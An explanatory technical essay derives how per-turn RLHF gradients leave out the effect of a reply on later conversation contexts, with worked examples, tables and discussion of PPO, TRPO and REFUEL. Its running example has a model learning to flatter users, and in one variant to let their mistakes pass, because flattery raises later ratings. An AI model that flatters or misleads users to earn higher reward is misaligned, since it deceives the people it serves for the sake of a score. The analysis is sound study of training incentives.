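# Whether the policy gradient flows through the context distribution in per-turn preference training

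## What is per-turn preference training, and why do its contexts depend on the model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system using people's judgements of what it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that a system could infer its objective from comparisons between behaviours, so its designer would not have to write the objective as a formula. Developers began using RLHF on language models in about 2019, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the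 reward model's ratings.

Per-turn preference training applies this method to conversations one reply at a time. The trainer takes a point in a conversation, has the model write the next reply, gets a score for that reply and updates the model on the score. From the second turn on, the model's input includes its own earlier replies and the user's responses to them, so training that changes the replies also changes the model's input later in the conversation.

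### How a reward model scores a reply

An annotator reads a context c, meaning everything the language model reads before it replies, and says which of two replies to it is better. A reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number, r(c, y), for a reply y in context c. The standard way of tying these numbers to the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

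P(y preferred to y′ in context c) = σ( r(c, y) − r(c, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The annotators' choices are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

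The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score in a context doesn't change the predicted choices, and the constant can differ between contexts. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeats the known result that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Comparisons therefore determine how much better one reply is than another in the same context, but not how a good reply in a friendly conversation compares with a good reply in a hostile one. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but a single shift across all prompts cannot determine that either. This doesn't matter when the prompts come from a fixed list, but it does when scores are added up over several turns, because a reply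 can then raise the total by leading to contexts where the reward model happens to score everything high.

### From scores to an update

The language model under training is the policy, written π_θ(y | c): the probability that the model with parameters θ writes reply y after reading context c. The trainer wants to raise the average score J(θ) over contexts and over the replies that the policy writes to them. A reply is a string of discrete words, so the trainer cannot change it by a tiny amount and follow the effect on the score back into θ. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the difficulty:

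∇J(θ) = E[ r(c, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | c) ].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and E is the average over sampled contexts and replies. The factor ∇ log π_θ(y | c) is the direction to move θ to make reply y more likely in context c. The reward sets the size of the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

In a given context c, the average reward is the sum of π_θ(y | c) · r(c, y) over all possible replies y, and only the probabilities depend on θ. Its gradient is therefore the sum of r(c, y) · ∇π_θ(y | c). Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this equals the average of r(c, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | c) over replies sampled from the policy. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need a derivative and could come from a neural network, a person's rating or a program that checks arithmetic.

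Suppose the model has only two replies, A with probability p = σ(θ) and B with probability 1 − p. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B, and the average update is p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B), which is the derivative of the average score p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the average update, but it makes the individual updates much larger and so noisier. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. Cai shows that this leaves the average update unbiased as long as the baseline does not depend on the reply.

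Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, builds on this formula. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward from a given context, and PPO replaces the raw reward with the advantage A, which is how much better the reply did than the critic's estimate. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of replies (one to four, according to Lambert), so after the first step the replies come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. To correct for this, PPO uses the ratio ρ = π_θ(y | c) / π_old(y | c) and maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where "clip" limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a reply with a positive advantage stops influencing the update once it is 20% more likely than under the old policy, and one with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. Within that range, PPO behaves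 much like the plain policy gradient. Trainers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since a policy optimised too hard against the reward model ends up exploiting its errors.

Whether the critic's predictions account for later turns in the conversation depends on where the episode ends. *VinePPO* (2024) describes the usual setup for language models, in which each reply is its own episode. The episode starts from the prompt, and every token (a word or a piece of one) gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score of the whole reply. Because these episodes contain no later turns, a critic trained on them uses the tokens so far to predict only the current reply's score.

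### Turning a conversation into single-turn examples

These methods expect a prompt and a reply, but a conversation contains a series of both. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes the common workaround. In a conversation, the user writes x_1, the model answers y_1, the user writes x_2, and so on up to the last reply y_H. The trainer treats everything before y_H as one long prompt and optimises y_H alone. The paper gives a well-known dialogue dataset from Anthropic as an example. A trainer can also cut the conversation at every turn, so that five replies yield five examples, each with a longer prompt than the one before. Both approaches are convenient because software written for single questions runs unchanged.

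Gao and colleagues object that stored histories can cause covariate shift, a mismatch between the contexts in training and the contexts in use. If the histories contain another model's replies, the policy learns to continue conversations that it would never have had, and then performs worse when continuing its own. The obvious remedy is to have the current policy write the earlier replies too, which makes the contexts "on-policy".

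That remedy does not determine what each reply gets credit for. A trainer can have the current model hold an entire conversation with a real or simulated user, then score each reply separately. The contexts then come from the current model's own conversations, but each update still treats its context as fixed.

### Two descriptions of the same conversation

Reinforcement learning has names for both views. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a context, chooses an action and gets a reward for it, but the action doesn't affect the next context. Choosing a headline for each new visitor to a website is roughly a contextual bandit problem. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the action also affects what comes next. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, usually with a discount factor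 that shrinks delayed rewards. In Lambert's thermostat example, switching the heater on changes the next temperature reading.

Standard RLHF fits the first description. The InstructGPT paper calls its set-up a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes one reply, issues a reward and ends the episode. Lambert writes that the completion does not define the next prompt.

A conversation as a whole fits the second description. Gao and colleagues take the transcript so far as the state and the model's complete reply as the action. The transition is the user's next message, which is random. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same state to train conversational agents. An MDP requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, and a state that contains the entire history satisfies this automatically.

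The literature also describes generating a single reply as an MDP. In the token-level view that Kaufmann and colleagues lay out, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The only randomness comes from the model's own choices, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. *Agent-R1* (2025) finds this view adequate for a single reply but too restrictive once a model interacts over several rounds. A paper can therefore correctly describe its training as an MDP over tokens while treating every conversation as a bandit over turns. A claim that a method accounts for the future is ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether that means the rest of the reply or the rest of the conversation.

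Treating a many-turn task as a bandit can be justified. *COBALT* (2026) does so for code generation, where a model writes a program, sees feedback and tries again. Rewards that arrive only at the end make it hard to tell which attempt deserves the credit, and collecting fresh multi-turn data after each update takes a lot of resources. The justification is one-step recoverability, which means that no single action lowers the best achievable total reward by more than one unit. A bad draft of a program does little lasting harm because the next draft can replace it. *COBALT* takes the argument that code generation has this property from earlier work. It is much less clear that ordinary conversation has it, because a user may lose patience and leave, or accept a false answer and build on it for the rest of the exchange.

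### Why the contexts depend on the model

Number the turns of a conversation t = 1 to H, where a turn is one complete reply by the model. The context c_t is everything the model reads before writing reply y_t, and r_t = r(c_t, y_t) is the reward for that reply. The first context is the user's opening message, and each later one adds a reply and a new message to the one before, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t, x_{t+1}). Write T(x_{t+1} | c_t, y_t) for the probability that the user responds with message x_{t+1}, and d_t for the context distribution, which says how likely each context is at turn t when the current policy has written the earlier replies. Then

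d_{t+1}(c_{t+1}) = d_t(c_t) · π_θ(y_t | c_t) · T(x_{t+1} | c_t, y_t).

The opening distribution d_1 does not depend on θ, because the user speaks first. Each later turn multiplies in another factor of the policy, so the probability of a context at turn five contains π_θ four times, once for each model reply in it. The user's rule T does not contain θ, because a user shown the same words responds the same way whichever model wrote them. The messages users send still depend on θ, because users are responding to the model's replies.

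For example, suppose a user writes that a program has stopped working but doesn't include the code. The model can ask to see the code or guess at a fix. Suppose also that users always paste in the code when asked and never do otherwise. If the model asks in 20% of conversations, 20% of second-turn contexts contain the code. If training raises the rate of asking to 60%, 60% of them do. The users and their habits are the same, so d_2 has changed only because θ has.

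Suppose annotators find a question slightly disappointing, so the reward model gives it 0.4 and a confident guess 0.6, and the second reply earns 0.9 when the code is there and 0.3 when it is not. Guessing scores higher on the first turn, but asking earns more over both turns, 1.3 against 0.9. Whether training produces a model that asks or one that guesses depends on whether the gradient for the first reply is multiplied by that reply's own score or by the two-turn total. The REINFORCE formula above assumes that contexts come from a fixed list, which is not true of a conversation after the first message. The question is whether the update reflects any of a reply's effect on what the user writes next.

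## What does the per-turn gradient leave out?

Suppose the trainer wants to raise the expected return J(θ), the average total rating r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H over conversations with the current model. Per-turn training instead aims to raise each rating separately. Differentiating J shows how the two aims differ.

Write v(c) for the expected rating of the model's reply in context c, so that v(c) = Σ_y π_θ(y | c) · r(c, y). The expected return is then a sum over turns and contexts:

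J(θ) = Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · v(c).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives one sum for each:

∇J(θ) = Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · ∇v(c) + Σ_t Σ_c ∇d_t(c) · v(c).

The sum containing ∇v measures the effect of changing the replies while the frequency of each context stays fixed. By the REINFORCE formula, it equals Σ_t E[ r_t · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | c_t) ], which is the per-turn gradient. The sum containing ∇d_t measures the effect of changing how often each context occurs while the replies to each context stay fixed. Per-turn training omits this second sum, the context term.

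*Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) splits the gradient the same way for Markov decision processes in general. Its objective is the expected discounted reward from each state onward, averaged over the states an agent visits. The gradient of this objective has one part for the change in the values of states and another for the change in the distribution of states. If the discount factor is zero, the value of a state is just the expected next reward, and the objective becomes the undiscounted return divided by the number of steps. The two parts are then the per-turn gradient and the context term, each divided by the number of steps.

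### From shifting contexts to credit for earlier replies

The context term contains ∇d_t, the rate at which contexts become more or less common as the model changes. Thomas and colleagues' derivation shows that estimating it doesn't require a model of how users respond, and the derivation becomes slightly simpler for conversations.

Start with the probability of a context at turn t. Unrolling the recursion for d_t back to the opening message gives a product over the earlier turns i = 1 to t − 1:

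d_t(c_t) = d_1(c_1) · Π_{i<t} π_θ(y_i | c_i) · T(x_{i+1} | c_i, y_i).

A single product is enough because c_t contains the whole transcript, so only one sequence of messages leads to it. In other decision problems many histories can end in the same state, and Thomas and colleagues have to sum over all of them.

Now take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and differentiate. Since d_1 and T do not contain θ, only the model's own factors survive. With g_i short for ∇ log π_θ(y_i | c_i),

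∇ log d_t(c_t) = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_{t−1}.

Since ∇d_t = d_t · ∇ log d_t, the context term is an average over sampled conversations:

Σ_t Σ_c ∇d_t(c) · v(c) = Σ_t E[ r_t · (g_1 + … + g_{t−1}) ].

The actual rating r_t can stand in for its expectation v(c_t), because c_t already fixes all the earlier g's. The last step changes the order of summation. Collecting the ratings that multiply each g_i, instead of the g's that multiply each rating, gives

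context term = Σ_i E[ g_i · (r_{i+1} + … + r_H) ].

Each reply's log-probability gradient is multiplied by the sum of all later ratings. Differentiating through the context distribution and crediting earlier replies with later rewards are therefore the same operation. Adding the per-turn gradient, which supplies r_i, gives the full gradient:

∇J(θ) = Σ_i E[ g_i · (r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_H) ].

In training code, the two gradients differ only in the number that multiplies g_i for each reply. The per-turn gradient uses r_i, and the full gradient uses the reward-to-go. Neither sends a derivative through the words of a context or through the user, but the user's behaviour still matters because it determines which conversations occur and what ratings they contain. Computing the full gradient therefore requires conversations that continue past the reply in question, since an example that stops after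 one reply has no later ratings to use.

Multiplying the whole return by the sum of all the g's gives the same answer, and for three turns the nine products look like this:

| | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_1 | per-turn gradient | context term | context term |
| g_2 | zero on average | per-turn gradient | context term |
| g_3 | zero on average | zero on average | per-turn gradient |

The lower-left products average to zero because a past rating is fixed before the model writes its next reply, and g_i averages to zero over the replies to any context, since their probabilities sum to one. A conversation of H turns has H products in the per-turn gradient and H(H − 1)/2 in the context term, or five and ten for a five-turn conversation. These counts don't determine the size of the omitted context term, since many of the products may be close to zero.

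Ordinary RLHF already includes the equivalent of the context term within a reply. Cai treats a single reply token by token, differentiates the undiscounted reward and gets the single-turn formula again, in which the score of the whole reply multiplies the gradient of every token. An early token therefore gets credit for the later tokens it leads to, but only up to the end of the reply.

The policy gradient theorem, the standard textbook result for the full gradient, includes the context term in a multiplier for expected future reward, so the derivative of the state distribution doesn't appear (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A trainer can instead estimate that derivative directly. *Derivatives of Logarithmic Stationary Distributions for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues, 2010) observed that most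 conventional methods neglect it or make no explicit use of it. Morimura and colleagues estimated the derivative of the log state distribution, which let them set the discount factor to zero and do without a value function. Their problem was harder than the conversational one, because a state that doesn't record its history gives no direct way to compute this derivative. A transcript records its history, so the derivative is exactly g_1 + … + g_{t−1}, which a trainer can compute from the model's own probabilities.

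The terms missing from an update depend on which factor the derivation holds constant. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that train a policy against a critic. One version writes the return as the critic's estimate for the opening action and differentiates it with the critic held constant, so the gradient covers only actions in the starting states. Applied to a chat model, it would credit the first reply with the whole rest of the conversation and give no update to any later reply, which is nearly the reverse of per-turn training. Wen and colleagues derived the missing terms with the same product rule and added estimates of them to an existing algorithm. The modified algorithm learned faster and reached better final performance on a small tabular problem and on continuous control tasks. This is only indirect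 evidence about the size of the effect in chat, because part of the correction was for error in the critic and they trained no language models.

### An example in which the two updates disagree

Let a conversation have two turns. At turn 1 the model flatters the user with probability p = σ(θ1) and otherwise gives a plain reply, where θ1 is a parameter that affects only this choice. Annotators rate flattery 0.5 and a plain reply 0.6. At turn 2 they rate any reply 0.9 if flattery came before it and 0.6 if a plain reply did, perhaps because a flattered user writes a friendlier and easier message. The expected return is

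p · (0.5 + 0.9) + (1 − p) · (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.2 + 0.2p,

so it rises with flattery. At p = 0.5, g_1 is +0.5 when the model flatters and −0.5 when it doesn't.

| First reply | g_1 | Own rating | Later rating | g_1 × own | g_1 × later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| Plain | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Average | | | | −0.025 | +0.075 |

The per-turn gradient is −0.025 and the context term is +0.075, so the full gradient is +0.05. With the same conversations and ratings, per-turn training makes flattery less common, while training on the return makes it more common. The second reply contributes nothing to either update, because its rating doesn't depend on what the model writes at turn 2.

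For a choice between two replies, the full gradient is p(1 − p) times the sum of the difference in the replies' own ratings (here −0.1) and the difference in the ratings that follow (here +0.3). The full and per-turn gradients have opposite signs only when the second difference has the opposite sign from the first and is larger in magnitude. If flattery had raised the second rating by only 0.05, the full gradient would have been −0.0125, weaker than the per-turn gradient but with the same sign.

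The same arithmetic applies to the user who reports a broken program without including the code. Asking for the code lowers the first rating by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.6. If the model asks 20% of the time, the per-turn gradient is −0.032 and the context term is +0.096. Here the omitted term would have taught the model to ask, which is useful. But the context term is the same whether the later rating is high because the user got help or because the user is in a good mood. Whether leaving it out protects users or makes the model less helpful to them therefore depends on what the later ratings measure.

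It also depends on whether the later ratings can be meaningfully compared across contexts, since preference comparisons determine scores only up to a constant in each context. Subtracting 0.3 from every score in the contexts that follow flattery leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It also leaves the per-turn gradient unchanged, because the constant acts as a baseline. But the second rating is now 0.6 however the conversation began, so the context term falls to zero and the full gradient to −0.025. In this example, preference comparisons determine the per-turn gradient but not the context term, so a trainer who switches to the full gradient with an ordinary reward model may be optimising a difference that no annotator expressed.

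Comparing whole conversations that share an opening avoids the problem, because the annotator judges both continuations from the same starting point. Gao and colleagues use rewards of this kind. They argue that learned reward models are accurate only on entire conversations, so their reward arrives once, after the last turn. The earlier replies have no rating of their own, which makes the per-turn gradient for those replies zero and leaves the context term as their only source of credit. The same happens when the only reward marks an outcome, such as a solved support request, an example given in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Strict per-turn training on an outcome reward would train only the reply that immediately precedes the outcome.

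*Iterative Policy Optimization* also lets a conversation end depending on the user's next message, so the model can influence the number of turns. Suppose every reply scores 0.6, and the user stays for a second turn with probability 0.9 after reply A and 0.8 after reply B. The per-turn gradient favours neither reply. The context term favours A by 0.54 to 0.48, since A leads to more rated turns. Adding 1 to every score widens the gap from 0.06 to 0.16, although no annotator's preference has changed. Subtracting 1 instead makes every score negative, so the context term favours B, which ends conversations sooner. With a fixed number of turns, adding a constant to all scores would have no effect.

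What the per-turn gradient omits also depends on what each turn's reward covers. In the same paper's formulation, the reward for a turn may depend on the user's next message. If the trainer scores a reply by the user's reaction, the per-turn gradient includes that reaction, and only effects from the next reply onward fall into the context term. Two systems that both train per turn can therefore differ in whether a reply gets credit for pleasing the user in the next message.

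### Estimating the missing term from samples

Some trainers do include the later ratings. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training agents that interact with users over several turns, tries several ways of turning raw ratings into credit. One gives every turn the same constant. Another, reward-to-go, gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The stated reason for reward-to-go is that the agent explores or solves part of the problem in some turns and delivers the result in a later one, so an early move that makes later success possible should get some credit.

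A constant equal to the conversation's total reward yields the full gradient on average, as the three-by-three grid of products shows, but with a lot of noise. *RTPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, objects that the total mixes a turn's own contribution with the effects of earlier states and later chance events. When those effects dominate, the paper argues, an update can assign the wrong credit and may even reverse the intended direction. It adds that subtracting the average return of a group of runs doesn't solve this, because runs that began with the same query have usually reached different states by turn k, so the group average doesn't compare actions taken in the same situation.

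This objection is strong for small batches but weaker as a claim about averages. If a trainer only subtracts the group's mean, the other runs' returns are independent of what this run did, so their effect on its update averages to zero. The run's own share of the mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G runs, without changing its direction. Rewards earned before a reply also add only noise that averages to zero. A trainer can remove them by using the reward-to-go, but the randomness after the reply remains, because credit for the reply's later effects has to come from the rewards that follow it.

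The flattery example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the second rating is randomly 0.5 higher or 0.5 lower, with equal probability, and we subtract the average return of 1.3 as a baseline. Each conversation then produces an update of +0.3 or −0.2, with equal probability, whichever first reply the model gave. The average is still +0.05, but the batch average is negative in about 15% of batches of 24 conversations. The per-turn update, with a baseline of 0.55, is −0.025 every time, so it has no noise but has the wrong sign with respect to the return. A trainer with few conversations per update might reasonably prefer a steady update that omits part of the credit, provided that the omitted part is small.

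Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing replies in the same context. Their method, REFUEL, picks a turn at random, has the current model write the conversation up to that turn, and samples two replies. It then finishes the conversation separately from each reply and scores both transcripts. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' expected future rewards. Both transcripts are identical before the chosen turn, so that part cannot distort the comparison. Randomness after the turn still can, and it now comes from two continuations.

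The method depends on continuing a conversation twice from the same point. Gao and colleagues call this trivial for text, since a trainer can just feed the partial transcript to the model again. That holds for their experiments, in which a language model plays the user. A real person who has read one reply can't go back and respond as if they had read the other, so a company training on its customers' conversations would need to use a simulator or compare different customers.

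### When the context term is zero

With one turn there are no earlier replies and d_1 doesn't depend on θ, so the per-turn gradient is the full gradient.

The context term is also zero when the contexts come from a fixed dataset. If the trainer draws contexts from a stored collection D, the frequency of each context is a constant, and the training objective is

J_D(θ) = E_{c∼D}[ v(c) ].

The per-turn update is the true gradient of J_D. It differs from the gradient of the deployment objective, which is the expected return in conversations where the model writes its own history.

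The gap can be large enough for a change to raise the dataset objective while lowering the return in deployment. Suppose that half of the stored second-turn contexts in the flattery example follow flattery, whatever the current model does. The dataset objective, summed over both turns, is then (0.6 − 0.1p) + 0.75. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 raises this objective from 1.30 to 1.31 but lowers the return in deployment from 1.30 to 1.28, because fewer users reach the second turn in the state that annotators score highly.

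Cai's comparison of the gradient used in RLHF with the full reinforcement-learning gradient helps separate two causes of such a gap. The RLHF gradient takes contexts from a static dataset and multiplies the log-probability gradient by the immediate reward, whereas the full gradient takes contexts from the policy's own behaviour and multiplies by the expected future reward. Cai notes that a policy trained with the full gradient must learn to reach "reward-rich states" as well as to collect the immediate reward. Using fresh contexts from the current model corrects the source of the contexts but not the multiplier. In the flattery example, fresh contexts would let the developer see the return falling, but the update to θ1 would still be −0.025.

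The context term also vanishes when, in every context c_i, the expected sum of later ratings is the same for every reply y_i the model might write. The later ratings then act as another baseline, and their product with g_i averages to zero. Cai's condition for treating RLHF as a bandit, that a reply has no effect on the next prompt, is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Users may respond differently to different replies, and the mix of contexts may change during training, without producing a context term, as long as the expected sum of later ratings doesn't depend on the reply. If the second rating in the flattery example were 0.6 in all cases, training would still change how many users arrive at turn 2 already flattered, but per-turn training would follow the gradient of the return exactly.

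One-step recoverability, the property that *COBALT* relies on for code generation, concerns the best achievable total reward, which assumes an excellent continuation. The context term depends on how the current model would continue, so recoverability isn't an approximate form of this condition, although it sounds like one. Even if a bad first draft is fully repairable in principle, the model being trained may repair it only a third of the time. Per-turn training then leaves out the large effect that the choice of first draft has on later ratings.

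## Does holding the contexts fixed make training myopic?

Holding the contexts fixed does not make training myopic. Training is myopic when its expected update gives a reply no credit for its effect on the ratings of later turns, and an update can treat every context as fixed and still give that credit in full. Whether training is myopic depends on the number that multiplies each reply's log-probability gradient.

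The per-turn gradient omits the derivative of the context distribution, but the standard formula for the full gradient doesn't contain that derivative either. The omission therefore doesn't show that per-turn training is myopic.

### Where the missing derivative went

The formula is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for Markov decision processes in general. For a conversation, let Q_t(c, y) be the expected sum of ratings from turn t onward if the model gives reply y in context c and then continues with its current policy. Let V_t(c) be the average of Q_t(c, y) over the policy's replies. Without discounting, the theorem becomes

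∇J(θ) = Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | c) · Q_t(c, y).

The context distribution d_t appears only as a weight. Sutton and colleagues considered this the key aspect of the result, because a trainer can estimate the sum by running the policy and using the contexts that come up.

The proof shows where the effect on later contexts has gone. The value of a reply is its own rating plus the value of the context that it leads to:

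Q_t(c, y) = r(c, y) + Σ_x T(x | c, y) · V_{t+1}(c, y, x).

Neither r nor the user's rule T contains θ, so differentiating V_t with the product rule gives

∇V_t(c) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | c) · Q_t(c, y) + Σ_y π_θ(y | c) · Σ_x T(x | c, y) · ∇V_{t+1}(c, y, x).

The first sum is the effect of changing the reply at turn t, with all its consequences included in Q_t. The second is the same kind of derivative one turn later, averaged over the contexts that the policy reaches. If we substitute the formula into itself until the last turn and average over opening messages, we get one copy of the first sum for every context, weighted by d_t(c).

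The first component of Q_t, r(c, y), therefore produces the per-turn gradient, and the expected later ratings in Q_t produce the context term. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can describe the theorem as a way to improve the policy "without explicitly differentiating the state distribution".

In the flattery example at p = 0.5, Q_1 is 1.4 for flattery and 1.2 for a plain reply. Increasing θ1 raises the probability of flattery at a rate of 0.25 and lowers the probability of a plain reply at the same rate, so the gradient is 0.25 × 1.4 − 0.25 × 1.2 = +0.05. This is the full gradient, even though the calculation doesn't use the share of users who arrive at turn 2 flattered.

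The mistake is to drop the derivative of d_t, as the theorem allows, and also replace Q with the immediate rating. Either step is valid on its own, so a trainer can use Q without the derivative of d_t or the immediate rating with it. Taking both steps leaves only the per-turn gradient, −0.025. Using Q together with the derivative of d_t counts the context term twice and gives −0.025 + 2 × 0.075 = +0.125.

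Baselines can lead to a related mistake. Sutton and colleagues noted that a learned estimate of Q has to get only the relative values of the replies in each context right. A trainer can therefore shift Q as a whole by an amount that depends only on the context, but this does not extend to shifting each rating inside Q. If a trainer subtracts from every rating the average rating in its own context, v(c_t), the later ratings average zero in every context, and crediting each reply with the sum of adjusted ratings from its turn onward gives the per-turn gradient again.

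### An objective with frozen contexts

PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), hold contexts fixed in a stronger sense. They take several steps, or one large one, on an objective whose contexts come from the policy before the update. The objective comes from Kakade and Langford's 2002 work on conservative policy iteration, and Cai sets out the derivation that TRPO uses.

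Let π be the old policy, π′ a candidate for the new one, and A_t(c, y) = Q_t(c, y) − V_t(c) the old policy's advantage. Then

J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_t Σ_c d′_t(c) · Σ_y π′(y | c) · A_t(c, y),

where d′_t is the context distribution under the new policy. To see why, note that the advantage of a reply is the average of r_t + V_{t+1}(c_{t+1}) − V_t(c_t). Added up over a conversation, the V's cancel except for the first, which leaves the total rating minus V_1(c_1). Averaged over the new policy's conversations, that is J(π′) − J(π).

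A trainer who is still choosing π′ has no conversations from it, and so cannot sample from d′_t. The surrogate objective L(π′) replaces d′_t with the old distribution d_t and leaves everything else alone:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · Σ_y π′(y | c) · A_t(c, y).

L treats the contexts as constants, but its gradient at π′ = π still equals the full gradient. Differentiating the exact identity produces one additional term, in which ∇d′_t(c) multiplies Σ_y π(y | c) · A_t(c, y). That sum is zero in every context because advantages are measured relative to the policy's own average. To first order, the advantages therefore already include the effect of a shift in the contexts.

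All of this assumes that the advantage includes future ratings. If A_t is only r(c, y) − v(c), the reply's advantage on its own turn, then the gradient of L is the per-turn gradient, though the rest of the algorithm is the same. The setup of the critic and episode boundaries determines which advantage a PPO run computes, as the next section explains.

### What goes wrong with large steps

Away from the old policy, L and J separate. A variant of the flattery example shows how far. Keep the first-turn ratings, 0.5 for flattery and 0.6 for a plain reply, and suppose the user's second message contains a mistake, which the model can correct or let pass. After a plain reply, annotators rate a correction 0.8 and letting the mistake pass 0.6. After flattery, they rate a correction 0.2 and letting it pass 0.9. A single parameter sets the probability q of correcting, whichever way the conversation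 began. The expected return is

J = 1.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q − 0.9pq.

Start from p = q = 0.1, where the return is 1.231. Flattery pays because the model rarely corrects anyone, and correcting pays because it rarely flatters anyone. The surrogate values each change as if the other habit stayed put:

L = 1.231 + 0.11(p′ − 0.1) + 0.11(q′ − 0.1).

| New p′ and q′ | Surrogate L | True return J |
|---|---|---|
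| 0.10 | 1.231 | 1.231 |
| 0.15 | 1.242 | 1.240 |
| 1.00 | 1.429 | 0.700 |

The small step works almost as predicted. The large step produces a model that flatters everyone and then corrects them, which is the worst possible combination. This failure depends on the shared parameter, since a model with a separate correction habit for flattered users would let their mistakes pass. Language models use the same parameters in every context, so such habits can easily carry over between them.

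TRPO shows that, with a discount factor γ per step, the gap |J(π′) − L(π′)| is at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage and α is the largest change in the reply distribution in any context. TRPO measures this change by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Cai's statement of the theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead and still squares it. The KL divergence is already roughly proportional to the square of a small change, so Cai's bound is too small for small steps, though Cai's footnote gives the original measure.

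The formula becomes infinite at γ = 1, but for H turns without discounting, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2H(H − 1)εα². In the example, the step to 0.15 has α = 0.05 and ε = 0.63, so the bound is about 0.006, while the actual gap is about 0.002. The gap shrinks with the square of the step, which is why TRPO penalises or limits the KL divergence from the old policy and PPO clips the probability ratio.

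PPO's ratio ρ corrects for changed replies only, so each context keeps the frequency it had under the old policy. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier replies:

d′_t(c_t) / d_t(c_t) = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_{t−1}.

If the current policy makes each of the four replies before turn five 20% more likely than the policy that generated the batch did, the context at turn five should get about 2.07 times its weight in the batch, but PPO leaves the weight unchanged. The objective therefore becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, until new conversations are sampled from the current policy. This error doesn't make the update myopic, because the advantage still includes credit for later turns.

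### Two separate choices

A trainer decides where the contexts come from and which ratings count toward a reply, and these two decisions are easy to confuse. The table shows the quantity that each combination improves, along with the expected update to θ1 in the original flattery example at p = 0.5. The users' opening messages are the same in both rows.

| | Credit for this turn only | Credit for later turns too |
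|---|---|---|
| **Contexts from a dataset** | The average rating of replies to stored contexts (−0.025) | The return of conversations that the current model continues from stored contexts (+0.05) |
| **On-policy contexts** | Each turn's rating, with the current mix of contexts taken as given (−0.025) | The expected return in deployment (+0.05) |

The sign of the update depends only on the column. InstructGPT, where every episode is one stored prompt and one reply, belongs in the top left. REFUEL, which finishes a conversation from two alternative replies and compares the results, belongs in the bottom right.

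The bottom-left cell is the most confusing, because generating whole conversations with the current model looks like multi-turn reinforcement learning even when no reply gets credit for later replies.

The top-right cell is the reverse case. The starting contexts may all be years old, but the training is not myopic. However, the update is the exact gradient of the return from the stored contexts only if the trainer also updates the model's replies in the continuation. If the trainer updates only the first new reply, training improves that reply as if the model's later replies will not change.

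The choice of row matters for a different reason, as the variant with corrections shows. Take p = q = 0.1 again and credit each reply with its own rating. With on-policy contexts, 10% of the second turns follow flattery, and the derivative of the average second rating with respect to q is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.11. If half of the stored second turns follow flattery, the derivative is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.25. Training on the stored contexts would teach the model to let mistakes pass, because those contexts overrepresent flattered users, whom it rarely meets. On-policy sampling removes this covariate shift.

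### Has RLHF overlooked the state distribution?

Cai compares RLHF with full reinforcement learning and points out the "largely overlooked fact" that in the full setting, states should come from the distribution the policy visits. An agent therefore has to act for many steps to estimate that distribution well. This reading of the theorem is right, since d_t is the current policy's state distribution.

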